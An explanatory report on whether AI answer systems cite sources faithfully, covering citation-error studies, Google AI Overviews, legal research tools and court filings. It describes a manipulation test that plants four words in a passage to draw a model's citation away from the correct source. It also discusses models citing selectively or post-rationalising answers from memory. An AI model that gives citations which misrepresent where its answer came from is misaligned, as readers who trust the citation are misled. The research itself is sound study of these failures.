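The answers in CITETRACE had an average of 6.8 scored citations (761,495 divided by 112,000). If each citation failed independently with a probability of 30.6%, the chance of at least one failure in an average answer would be

1 − (1 − 0.306)^6.8 ≈ 0.92

The observed share is lower. The figures for the ten models imply that roughly 75% of the about 86,800 answers with at least one scorable citation contained an unsupported one. The gap widens if the formula is applied only to these answers, because they averaged 8.8 citations and it would then give 96%.

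One reason is that errors cluster in some answers, while others have none. A model may cite the same unhelpful page several times, or cite three pages for a sentence that none of them supports. Some questions also have few good pages to cite.

The number of citations also varies from answer to answer, which lowers the share of answers with at least one error even when errors are independent. If a model gets 13% of its citations wrong, two answers with ten citations each both have a 75% chance of containing an error. If one answer has a single citation and the other has 19, the chances are 13% and 93%, which average 53%. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. If clustering explains much of it, a reader who finds one bad citation should be more suspicious of the others in the same answer.

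### Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that 11.0% of the claims in these summaries, which appear above Google's search results, had no clear support in the cited pages. Petrova (2026) reported the result as one claim in nine in an article for the news site PsyPost, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*.

Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers sent Google 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. The unsupported claims were of three kinds:

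- No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims. One overview wrote that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival, but the cited pages named other sellers.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7%. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, while a cited page explained that it would only loop around it.
- The cited pages disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4%.

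The real rate is probably lower than 11.0%. The researchers did not download pages from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the references. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Some pages had also changed before the researchers saved them. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support, mainly because the overviews gave live weather figures that were out of date by the time they were checked.

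Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 Grok verdicts, including all 20 that labelled a claim as missing from the sources. However, they checked each verdict against the references that Grok had matched to the claim, and Grok was instructed to list none for missing claims. If the annotators did not search the sources themselves, they could not have found support that Grok had overlooked.

CITETRACE's failure rate is almost three times as high, but the studies differ too much to conclude that Google's overviews are three times as reliable as other systems. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, and half of the overviews cited at least eight pages. In CITETRACE, the specific page cited for a claim had to support it. The questions also differed, since more than half of the trending searches were about sport. Google's own Gemini models failed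 on 30% to 33% of citations in CITETRACE.

Errors also cluster in some of the overviews. If errors were independent, an error rate of 11.0% across about 13 claims per overview would leave 78% of overviews with at least one error. The observed share was 58%.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

These studies test whether a citation is correct, meaning that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) calls a correct citation faithful only if the source also helped cause the claim. A post-rationalised citation is therefore correct but not faithful.

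Like GopherCite, most models write the claim before the citation. In the library example, "1911" is already part of the input when the model chooses a source pointer, and the model only needs to find a passage that fits the sentence, regardless of where the year came from.

The definition is hard to apply when the model's memory matches the source. Suppose the model gives "1911" a probability of 0.7 without the town history and 0.95 with it. The town history clearly had some influence, but the model would probably have written "1911" without it. Researchers therefore change the sources and check whether the answer or the citation changes, or they examine the model's internal calculations.

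### Which parts of a model produce a citation

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They gave it simple questions, each with a one-sentence document, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. They asked each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with a distractor, a sentence of similar structure that doesn't answer the question. When the question was about the capital of Uganda, the relevant document said that Kampala is the capital.

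They then used activation patching, which copies some of the numbers that the model calculates in one run into the other run. The outcome is how strongly the model prefers an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. They call this preference the logit difference and compute a score for each patch:

score = (patched − distractor) / (relevant − distractor)

Each term is the logit difference in that run. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means it had no effect.

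The question is identical in both runs, but copying the model's internal representation of the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name in the question when the same name appears in the document, and that this mark later determines whether the model cites.

No single component controls the citation decision. Disrupting one component in the middle of the model removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring any single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be if the model cited documents because it had taken the answer from them.

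The researchers could also change how often the model cited without changing its answers much. Strengthening the components that favour citation by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations. Weakening the components necessary for citation by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. This suggests that whether the model cites is at least partly separate from how it finds the answer.

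The evidence for name matching is weaker than it appears, because names were the main difference between the relevant and irrelevant documents. A better test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The main experiments also show only whether the model adds a citation, not how it chooses among several sources. The same adjustment, tried on 6,808 harder questions with several documents, raised the share with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components therefore affect citation there too, but are far from enough to make it correct.

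### Moving a citation with four words

Khan and Bhuyan tested how easily a model's citation moves from one passage to another. They gave Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, a question with five retrieved passages and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from the model's sentence to the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again.

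In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, even though the article about Ledger was still in its input.

The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage, after subtracting how often the model cited that passage without the added words.

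| Question set | Retrieved passage that the answer had not cited | Passage taken from an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The subtraction changes nothing for the retrieved passages, because removing the four words restores the original input, and the model was run so that the same input always produces the same answer. For the unrelated passages, Khan and Bhuyan ran separate controls on this model and three others trained from it. In those controls, the models cited the unrelated passage without the added words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

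In a third version, the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited that passage somewhere in 100% of cases without the added words, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited, and in 79% to 90% of cases with them. The control matters because the second figure alone could be mistaken for a huge effect.

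Reinforcement learning had trained the three other models to search, rewarding them mainly for correct final answers. None resisted the planted words significantly better than the original, and one did slightly worse on RAGTruth. The test would probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible. The test also gave the models fixed passages, whereas in training they could run their own searches.

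Khan and Bhuyan's estimate of one unfaithful citation in seven is slightly high for this model, since pooling the three Wikipedia sets gives 12.9%, or about one in eight. More importantly, that figure measures how often a citation moves when someone tampers with the passages, not how often the original citation was unfaithful. The model may well have used the article about Ledger the first time.

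Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that even the moved citations can be explained another way. The altered passage contains words from the answer, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. But in the unrelated passages, four stray words are poor evidence for a whole sentence. The experiment does show that matching words can draw a citation away from a better source.

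### Changing the fact in every source

Abbas and colleagues tested the answer itself, using the method suggested earlier for the library date. They took a value from the answer, usually a date, and replaced it with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. If the model still gave the original value, they counted the answer as coming from parametric memory. They discarded most cases in which the model gave both values or neither.

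The main test used up to 800 factual questions per model and five Wikipedia passages per question. The last column counts only answers that came from memory.

| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
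| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, perhaps because they have memorised more facts. But size isn't the only factor, since Llama had a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice as large. The four models with at least three billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for their other answers. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from a citation about where the answer came from. None of these models is close to the current frontier, where the rate could be quite different.

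The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. By default they shifted it by 18 to 40 years. With a shift of two to five years, the share of answers from memory fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 8.5% for the 14B model. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model seems more likely to answer from memory when the passage looks obviously wrong, and it may not have done so with an unaltered page.

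The test can also miss reliance on memory. A model might normally answer "1911" from its weights but switch to "1935" when every passage gives that year. The test would then count the model as relying on the passages, even though its normal answer came from memory. Because the test measures which source the model follows when the two conflict, its rates can't be read directly as the share of unused citations in ordinary answers.

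The measured rates depend heavily on small details of the method. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, which sometimes still contained the original date. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5 14B gave the altered value, then stated the original one and objected that the source seemed wrong. The researchers hadn't planned for this. The 13.3% share from memory counts these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise it to 20%, but an objection like this is probably the most useful reply a reader could get.

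### Why support checkers miss the problem

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory using a model that judges whether one text supports another. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random answer from memory as more suspicious than a random answer from the passages. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5 7B, the detector scored 0.53 when given only the cited passage.

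They argue that this failure is built into the method, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. The argument makes sense for ordinary documents, but their experiment doesn't test it. They had replaced the original date in every passage, so no passage could agree with an answer from memory. None of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the date they gave, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers that came from the passages. Searching each cited passage for the answer's date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The result mainly shows that this checker was bad at detecting wrong dates.

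The most promising signal comes from comparing the probability of the disputed value with and without the passages. If "1911" is already very likely without them, the answer may come from the model's training. These methods had an average AUROC of 0.79, but Abbas and colleagues found that acting on the signal didn't make the citations better reflect the sources the model used. They explain that the signal measures whether the model could produce the value without the passages, not whether it used them.

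This is made worse by how few answers come from memory. Suppose 82 of 1,000 answers do, and a detector catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 25% of the rest. It would correctly flag about 57 answers and wrongly flag about 230, so about four out of five warnings would be false.

### Whether an unused but correct citation harms the reader

A reliable reference is good evidence for a claim even if the claim did not come from it. For example, people often remember a date and then look up a reference for it. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce.

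An unused source can even be better evidence than a used one. If the model copied "1911" from the town history, finding the year there shows only that it copied correctly. If the model remembered the year and the history agrees, the reader may have two sources that point the same way. (They aren't independent if the model learned the date from that same history during training.)

The agreement is weaker evidence when a model can easily find a matching page for a wrong answer. Suppose a model remembers 900 of 1,000 dates correctly, and finds a matching page for 810 of the right dates and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. A reader who sees a match can then be 97.6% confident in the date (810 out of 830), up from 90%. If the model puts its guess into the search query, it may find a match for 60 of the wrong dates, which lowers the figure to 93.1%. If it finds a match for every wrong date, the citation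 gives the reader no extra reason to trust the answer.

The main risk for a reader who checks citations is therefore that the model may cite sources selectively. If one retrieved page gives 1911 and three give 1912, a model that learned 1911 in training may cite the one page that agrees and omit the others. The citation is correct, so the reader would discover the disagreement only by reading a second source.

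Khan and Bhuyan consider post-rationalisation worse than an ordinary error, because a careful reader who checks the citation is reassured. Their Batman example doesn't quite show this. Anyone who reads the altered passage will see that it summarises a television episode and ends with an unfinished sentence about Heath Ledger. The passage would fool a reader or program that only searches the page for the right words.

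The harm is clearer for people who rely on the system to follow its documents and don't check each answer. Suppose a hospital changes the recommended dose in its guidelines. A model that learned the old dose in training may keep giving it while citing the new guideline. Before the change, the guideline supported the answer, although the model wasn't using it. Now the guideline no longer supports the answer. Anyone who opens it can see the error, but a nurse who trusts the citation without opening it will get the wrong dose.

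## Legal research tools sold as free of invented cases

Legal research should suit grounding well because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate the American market, maintain large collections of cases and statutes and track which decisions later courts have overruled. Their AI tools answer from these collections and link to them. Stanford researchers tested three such tools in 2024 and found that between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer. Most of the errors they described involved real cases.

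### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis launched its Lexis+ AI tool in October 2023, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read literally, the promise covers only the citations, not the sentences that contain them.

LexisNexis has not used the phrase "hallucination-free" consistently. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen admitted that the launch had "raised some eyebrows". A British version of Wellen's article, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, left the phrase out. By May 2025, the company was promising that citations are "real, verifiable, and linked to primary legal sources", and that the tool reduces the risk of hallucination (LexisNexis, 2025).

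Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, made a broader claim. Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, said in an interview that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", as quoted in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). But it wasn't clear what the company counted as a hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Stanford study, reports that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant any plausible answer that is completely false. A tool that invents no sources can still hallucinate by the second definition.

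### How the Stanford study scored answers

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't choose questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

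Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4, which had no documents to search. They scored every answer by hand. Another person scored 48 of the answers without seeing the first scores, and the two agreed on 85.4% of them.

The researchers illustrate their labels with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

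| Answer | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

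"Grounded" has a stricter meaning here than in most computer science. An answer that faithfully summarises a retrieved case from the wrong state is misgrounded, because that case doesn't settle the question.

### Error rates and unanswered questions

The table's fifth column gives the share of answers that were hallucinated, not counting incomplete answers. The last column excludes refusals.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers | Average length |
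|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% to 19% | 47% to 50% | 175 words |

(The published shares for Ask Practical Law AI don't quite add up to 100%, hence the ranges.)

Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it often lacked the necessary document. It left many questions unanswered, and about half of the answers it did give were hallucinated. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall. But when Magesh and colleagues counted only direct responses, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

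Westlaw's hallucination rate partly reflects the length of its answers, because one false statement makes a whole answer count as hallucinated. If its errors were spread evenly through its text, complete answers as short as those from Lexis+ AI would contain an error about 30% of the time instead of 44%. Length could explain more than half of the gap between the two tools' rates.

These are rates per answer, so they can't be compared directly with the share of unsupported citations in CITETRACE. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose hard questions to find out whether RAG had solved the problem, as the vendors' marketing implied, so these aren't everyday error rates.

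### A real case cited for a rule it abolished

One Lexis+ AI answer concerns a driver who can't produce identification. According to the answer, the police may make a limited search of places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It also says that a court upheld such a search in *Arturo D.*, and it cites *People v. Lopez*.

Both cases are real, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.*, so the answer presents a rule as current law while citing the decision that abolished it.

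This error is easy to miss. A court that overrules an earlier decision usually describes the old rule first, so a lawyer who opens *Lopez* and searches for the relevant words will probably find them. The lawyer has to read on to the court's conclusion to learn that the rule no longer applies. A program that checks for similar wording could miss the error for the same reason.

### Why law is hard for retrieval

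Most retrieval systems look for documents that resemble the question, but in law similar wording can belong to an unrelated subject. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit against an airline over a fatal crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The real issue was negligence, which a lawyer would have identified before searching.

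Overruled cases cause a different problem because they stay in the collection, and their text doesn't change when they stop being good law. Westlaw marks them with a red flag, but the researchers found answers from its tool that gave rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer and leaves out any flagged case. If so, the flags made these answers worse, because the false statement stays in the answer without the citation that would have shown the reader it was wrong.

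The right rule also depends on which court is deciding. In one answer, Westlaw's tool presented a ruling by a panel of judges as the position of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, although the court's larger "en banc" bench had overruled the panel. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes judging each claim by whether its source has the authority to support it, given the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case.

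Retrieval doesn't explain all the errors, however. Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the lists of retrieved documents and estimated what had contributed to each error. An error could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
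| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool often found relevant material but misstated what it said. For example, it wrote that under *Robers v. United States*, collateral that a lender receives counts as a return of part of the loan money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite, and a better search engine would not have prevented the mistake.

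### The dispute over which product was tested

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LexisNexis promoted that version as a win over its rival in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong product. Its statement, printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), said that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching primary law and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. LawSites added that Dahn's "nearly zero" remark was about AI-Assisted Research, so the study had applied it to a different product. According to LawSites, the researchers responded that Thomson Reuters had denied their repeated requests for access.

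Thomson Reuters fairly objected that Ask Practical Law AI was unsuitable for the test, and this probably explains why the tool left so many questions unanswered. But when the researchers tested AI-Assisted Research later that month, it hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Dahn replied that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The Stanford figure was 42%. The researchers' treatment of incomplete answers may explain part of the difference, but excluding those answers raises the Stanford figure only to 56%. Easier questions or more lenient scoring would have to account for the rest, and we can't tell which from a single percentage.

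In *AI on Trial*, a separate post for Thomson Reuters, Colbert wrote that the tools should never replace a thorough research process. This advice is sound but hard to reconcile with a hallucination rate of nearly zero.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The 2024 results describe older software. Lexis+ with Protégé has replaced Lexis+ AI, according to LawFuel's *LexisNexis Unveils Lexis+ with Protégé*. In 2026 Thomson Reuters opened early access to a rebuilt version of CoCounsel, its legal assistant, and promised that every citation would link to a source the lawyer can read. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, points out that such a link doesn't show that the source supports the sentence or is still good law.

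The most detailed newer comparison is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. In July 2025, the company gave 200 research questions from law firms to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

On the questions they answered, the specialist tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, but the specialist tools scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. Overall, the four products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. These are average marks, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong, and the scores can't be compared with the Stanford error rates.

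Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall.

The scoring also gave partial marks for some answers that strict grounding would forbid. For example, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law, then answered from what it had learned in training.

The results may make the industry look better than it is, because Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Of the three largest legal research platforms, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and vLex withdrew, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, which summarises a LawSites article. The test therefore can't confirm the claim in Thomson Reuters' *When AI Hallucinations Hit the Courtroom* that AI built on curated legal databases is at least 95% accurate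 and public AI 60% to 70%. But ChatGPT matched the specialist tools in the test, which casts doubt on the size of that gap.

Evidence from users of the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools is anecdotal. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one participant complained that these tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. The Stanford researchers had found the same fault a year earlier.

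Automated checking doesn't yet solve the problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working in several steps, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was 55.0%, which means only about four in ten of its warnings were right if both figures count the same warnings. All five models struggled with the subtler kinds of error.

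### Two court filings

Courts have dealt with AI hallucinations in at least 2,203 matters, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026, according to a public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) observes that consumer chatbots seem to account for most of the reported incidents. A few involve specialist tools, but it can be hard to establish what those tools did.

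In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a special master appointed by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) found that about nine of the 27 citations in a ten-page brief were wrong. At least two of the cited cases did not exist. The special master had found the citations persuasive until he looked them up. He struck the brief and ordered the two law firms to pay $31,100.

The order attributes the errors to "AI tools" in general. The lawyer who prepared the brief's outline said in an attached sworn declaration that he had used CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, and briefly Google's Gemini. He did not know whether one of them had returned false information or he had made mistakes in copying. The court record therefore doesn't show which tool invented the cases, or whether a specialist tool made any of the errors.

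Thomson Reuters investigated and found no evidence that CoCounsel or Westlaw was the source, according to Assie (2025), in *AI in Legal*. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the post doesn't explain how the company reached it. According to the declaration, the lawyer had used Gemini to look for cases about insurers accused of bad faith, and one of the invented cases, *Booth v. Allstate*, was supposedly about that. This supports the company's conclusion only weakly, because the whole lawsuit concerned an insurer's alleged bad faith.

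The record is much clearer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). A court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, which produced the first draft of an appeal brief. He then spent six hours adding to it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Every authority questioned was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them. The brief also misstated two decisions. It claimed the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

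Software that copies quotations from the source, like the designs described earlier, would have prevented the three false quotations but not the error about *Washington*, which was in the brief's own description of a real case.

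## What readers gain and lose as answers move from quotation to synthesis

Readers can check an exact quotation quickly, but they may have to work out the answer themselves. If they get a summary instead, they have to judge whether the sources justify it. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured this trade-off by having people rate and check answers that ranged from raw extracts to free synthesis. Raters found the freer answers more useful, but those answers had weaker support and took longer to check. Most of the gain in usefulness probably comes from cutting long extracts down to quotations. A short summary that adds nothing to its sources provides much of the rest.

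### Five kinds of answer

Worledge and colleagues define each kind of answer by how its sentences relate to the quotes they cite. In the table, u is a sentence in the answer and Q is the set of quotes cited for it. Q ⇒ u means the sentence follows from the quotes. Q ⇔ u means the quotes also follow from the sentence, so both contain the same information.

| Kind of answer | Relation to the quotes | What the writer may do |
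|---|---|---|
| Extracts | u is itself a quote | Show passages from the sources and nothing else |
| Quotation | Q ⇔ u, with every quote word for word in u | Join exact quotes with a few linking words |
| Paraphrase | Q ⇔ u | Reword the quotes without leaving anything out |
| Entailed summary | Q ⇒ u | Reword, leave things out and draw conclusions |
| Free synthesis | Q ⇒ only the cited claims in u | Do all of this and add claims that have no citation |

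Strict grounding permits the first four kinds and rules out free synthesis.

One test question is whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer consists of four quotations. According to them, the Argentine director Enrique Dawi directed the first film, which is also Argentine, and the British director Reg Traviss directed the second. The reader has to infer from this that the answer is no. The paraphrase rewords all four quotations and also leaves out the conclusion, because the definition doesn't let a paraphrase skip steps in the reasoning. The entailed summary begins with "No" and gives both nationalities in a single sentence. A free synthesis could also compare the films' reviews, which are not covered in any of the quotations.

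These examples also show how hard the definitions are to meet. The paraphrase describes Dawi, an Argentine director, as known for his contributions to Argentine cinema, and Traviss as known for his work in the British film industry. Neither description gives the man's nationality, which is what the question asks about. The summary gives both nationalities, but it doesn't cite the quotation that calls Dawi Argentine. The quotations it cites show only that his film was Argentine.

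### How the experiment worked

The researchers used 480 questions of four kinds. Some were real Google searches, and some were searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader (aged eight or nine). Others required facts from several Wikipedia articles, like the one about the directors, and the rest asked for medical advice. For the first two kinds, software retrieved passages from the web. The other two came with passages selected in advance to contain the answer.

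The researchers built five of the seven systems that answered the questions, one for each kind of answer, and gave all five the same evidence. GPT-4 wrote each quoted answer ten times, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote that version as a paraphrase, a summary and a free synthesis, and a separate prompt matched each new sentence to the quotes. The evidence was therefore in place before the answers were written, as in the Attribute First method.

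The other two systems added at least some citations after writing the answer. In one, GPT-4 answered without any documents, and Google's Vertex software then looked for passages to cite. The other was Google's Gemini, as it was in August and September 2024, with its "Double-check response" feature.

Thirty-one paid annotators, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, judged the answers on five measures:

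- **Fluency**, from 1 to 3.
- **Perceived utility**, also from 1 to 3, for how useful the answer seemed.
- **Citation precision**, the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence.
- **Citation coverage**, the share of sentences whose sources together support every claim.
- **Checking time**, the time an annotator took to decide whether a cited sentence had full support.

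Because some people read faster than others, the researchers divided each checking time by the same annotator's average for quoted sentences. Only 14 of the 31 annotators checked the Vertex and Gemini systems' citations in a later round. They also checked quoted answers again to provide a new baseline.

### Support falls as the wording gets freer

Choosing the evidence first kept precision between 95% and 100%, even for free synthesis. Vertex and Gemini, the two systems that added citations afterwards, did worse. In a hand-reviewed sample, 34 of 193 Vertex citations and 28 of 244 Gemini citations supported no claim in their sentence. Most of these citations pointed to passages that only shared keywords with the sentence. Khan and Bhuyan later exploited the same weakness by planting four words.

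Coverage fell much further, to 43.4% for GPT-4 with Vertex and 15.0% for Gemini. The table's coverage figures come from the counts in the paper's failure analysis and differ slightly from the headline rates, probably because they include sentences that needed no citation.

| Kind of answer | Average length | Citations per cited sentence | Coverage, all sentences | Coverage, sentences with a citation |
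|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 57 words | 1.19 | 90% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 60 words | 1.33 | 89% | 92% |
| Entailed summary | 33 words | 1.90 | 85% | 88% |
| Free synthesis | 38 words | 1.75 | 76% | 85% |
| GPT-4, citations from Vertex | 34 words | 3.14 | 43% | 70% |
| Gemini | 48 words | 1.00 | 17% | 56% |

The last column shows that Gemini's 15.0% is low mostly because it left out citations. About 970 of its 1,157 sentences without full support had no citation, which readers can easily see. When Gemini did cite a source, the source fully supported the sentence a little more than half the time, which is still the worst result in the table.

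A relevant citation that supports only part of a sentence is more troublesome for readers, who may see that the source is on the right subject and not notice the missing detail. One Gemini answer stated that a Lana Del Rey song came out in 2013 on the soundtrack of *The Great Gatsby*, but the cited passage confirmed only the soundtrack, not the date. Sentences with such partial support made up 2.5% of the quoted answers, 6.6% of the paraphrases, 9.9% of the summaries and 12.4% of the free syntheses.

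Quoted answers can have a similar fault. Of 1,383 sampled citations from such answers, only three gave no support, and all three took words out of context. One answer about property rights in India quoted an option from a multiple-choice question on an exam website.

### What it costs to check a sentence

Annotators took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrase than a quotation, even though both convey the same information. Sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took about three times as long as quoted ones. They had more than three citations each, so there was more to read, but Gemini's sentences had only one citation each and also took longer to check than those from any of the systems Worledge and colleagues built. The pattern held among fully supported sentences, so errors alone don't explain the extra time.

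These figures are for single sentences, and the summaries in the experiment contained only 776 sentences, compared with 1,381 in the quoted answers. If both sets covered the same number of questions, each summary sentence could take almost 80% longer to check before a whole summary took longer than a whole quoted answer. When the researchers timed whole answers, the summaries took about as long to check as the quoted answers, or longer, despite being little more than half the length. A summary therefore saves no time for a reader who wants to verify everything, though it may not take much longer, and a quotation is better for a reader who wants to verify one sentence.

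Quotation had an advantage partly because the researchers told annotators they could trust every quotation to match its source word for word, since software had checked this. Readers can trust a product's quotations in this way only if the product runs the same check. If the model types its own quotations, readers also have to compare the wording with the source.

Annotators also had an easier job than most readers, because the interface displayed the cited passage beside each sentence with the relevant words highlighted. The researchers paid $2.55 for five answers and aimed for $16 an hour, which implies just under two minutes per answer, including the ratings. Checking without supplied sources costs far more, at about $7.50 per claim in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026). Three annotators labelled each claim, so one person's check may have cost about a third of that,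 which is still several times the price of checking a whole answer in the Stanford experiment.

Time matters to professional readers too. In a survey of 203 people for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 87.7% named time constraints as an obstacle to verifying citations, and 47.3% said checking them took substantial mental effort.

### How much more useful the freer answers were

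Worledge and colleagues report that perceived utility rose by "over 200%" from the extracts to the answers from GPT-4 with Vertex. This is impossible on a scale from 1 to 3, where the largest possible rise is exactly 200% and would require every extract to score 1 and every GPT-4 answer to score 3. In their abstract, they put the rise at "as much as 200%", which is possible but unlikely. They may have meant that utility rose to more than 200% of its starting value, for example from 1.3 to 2.7, which is a rise of just over 100%.

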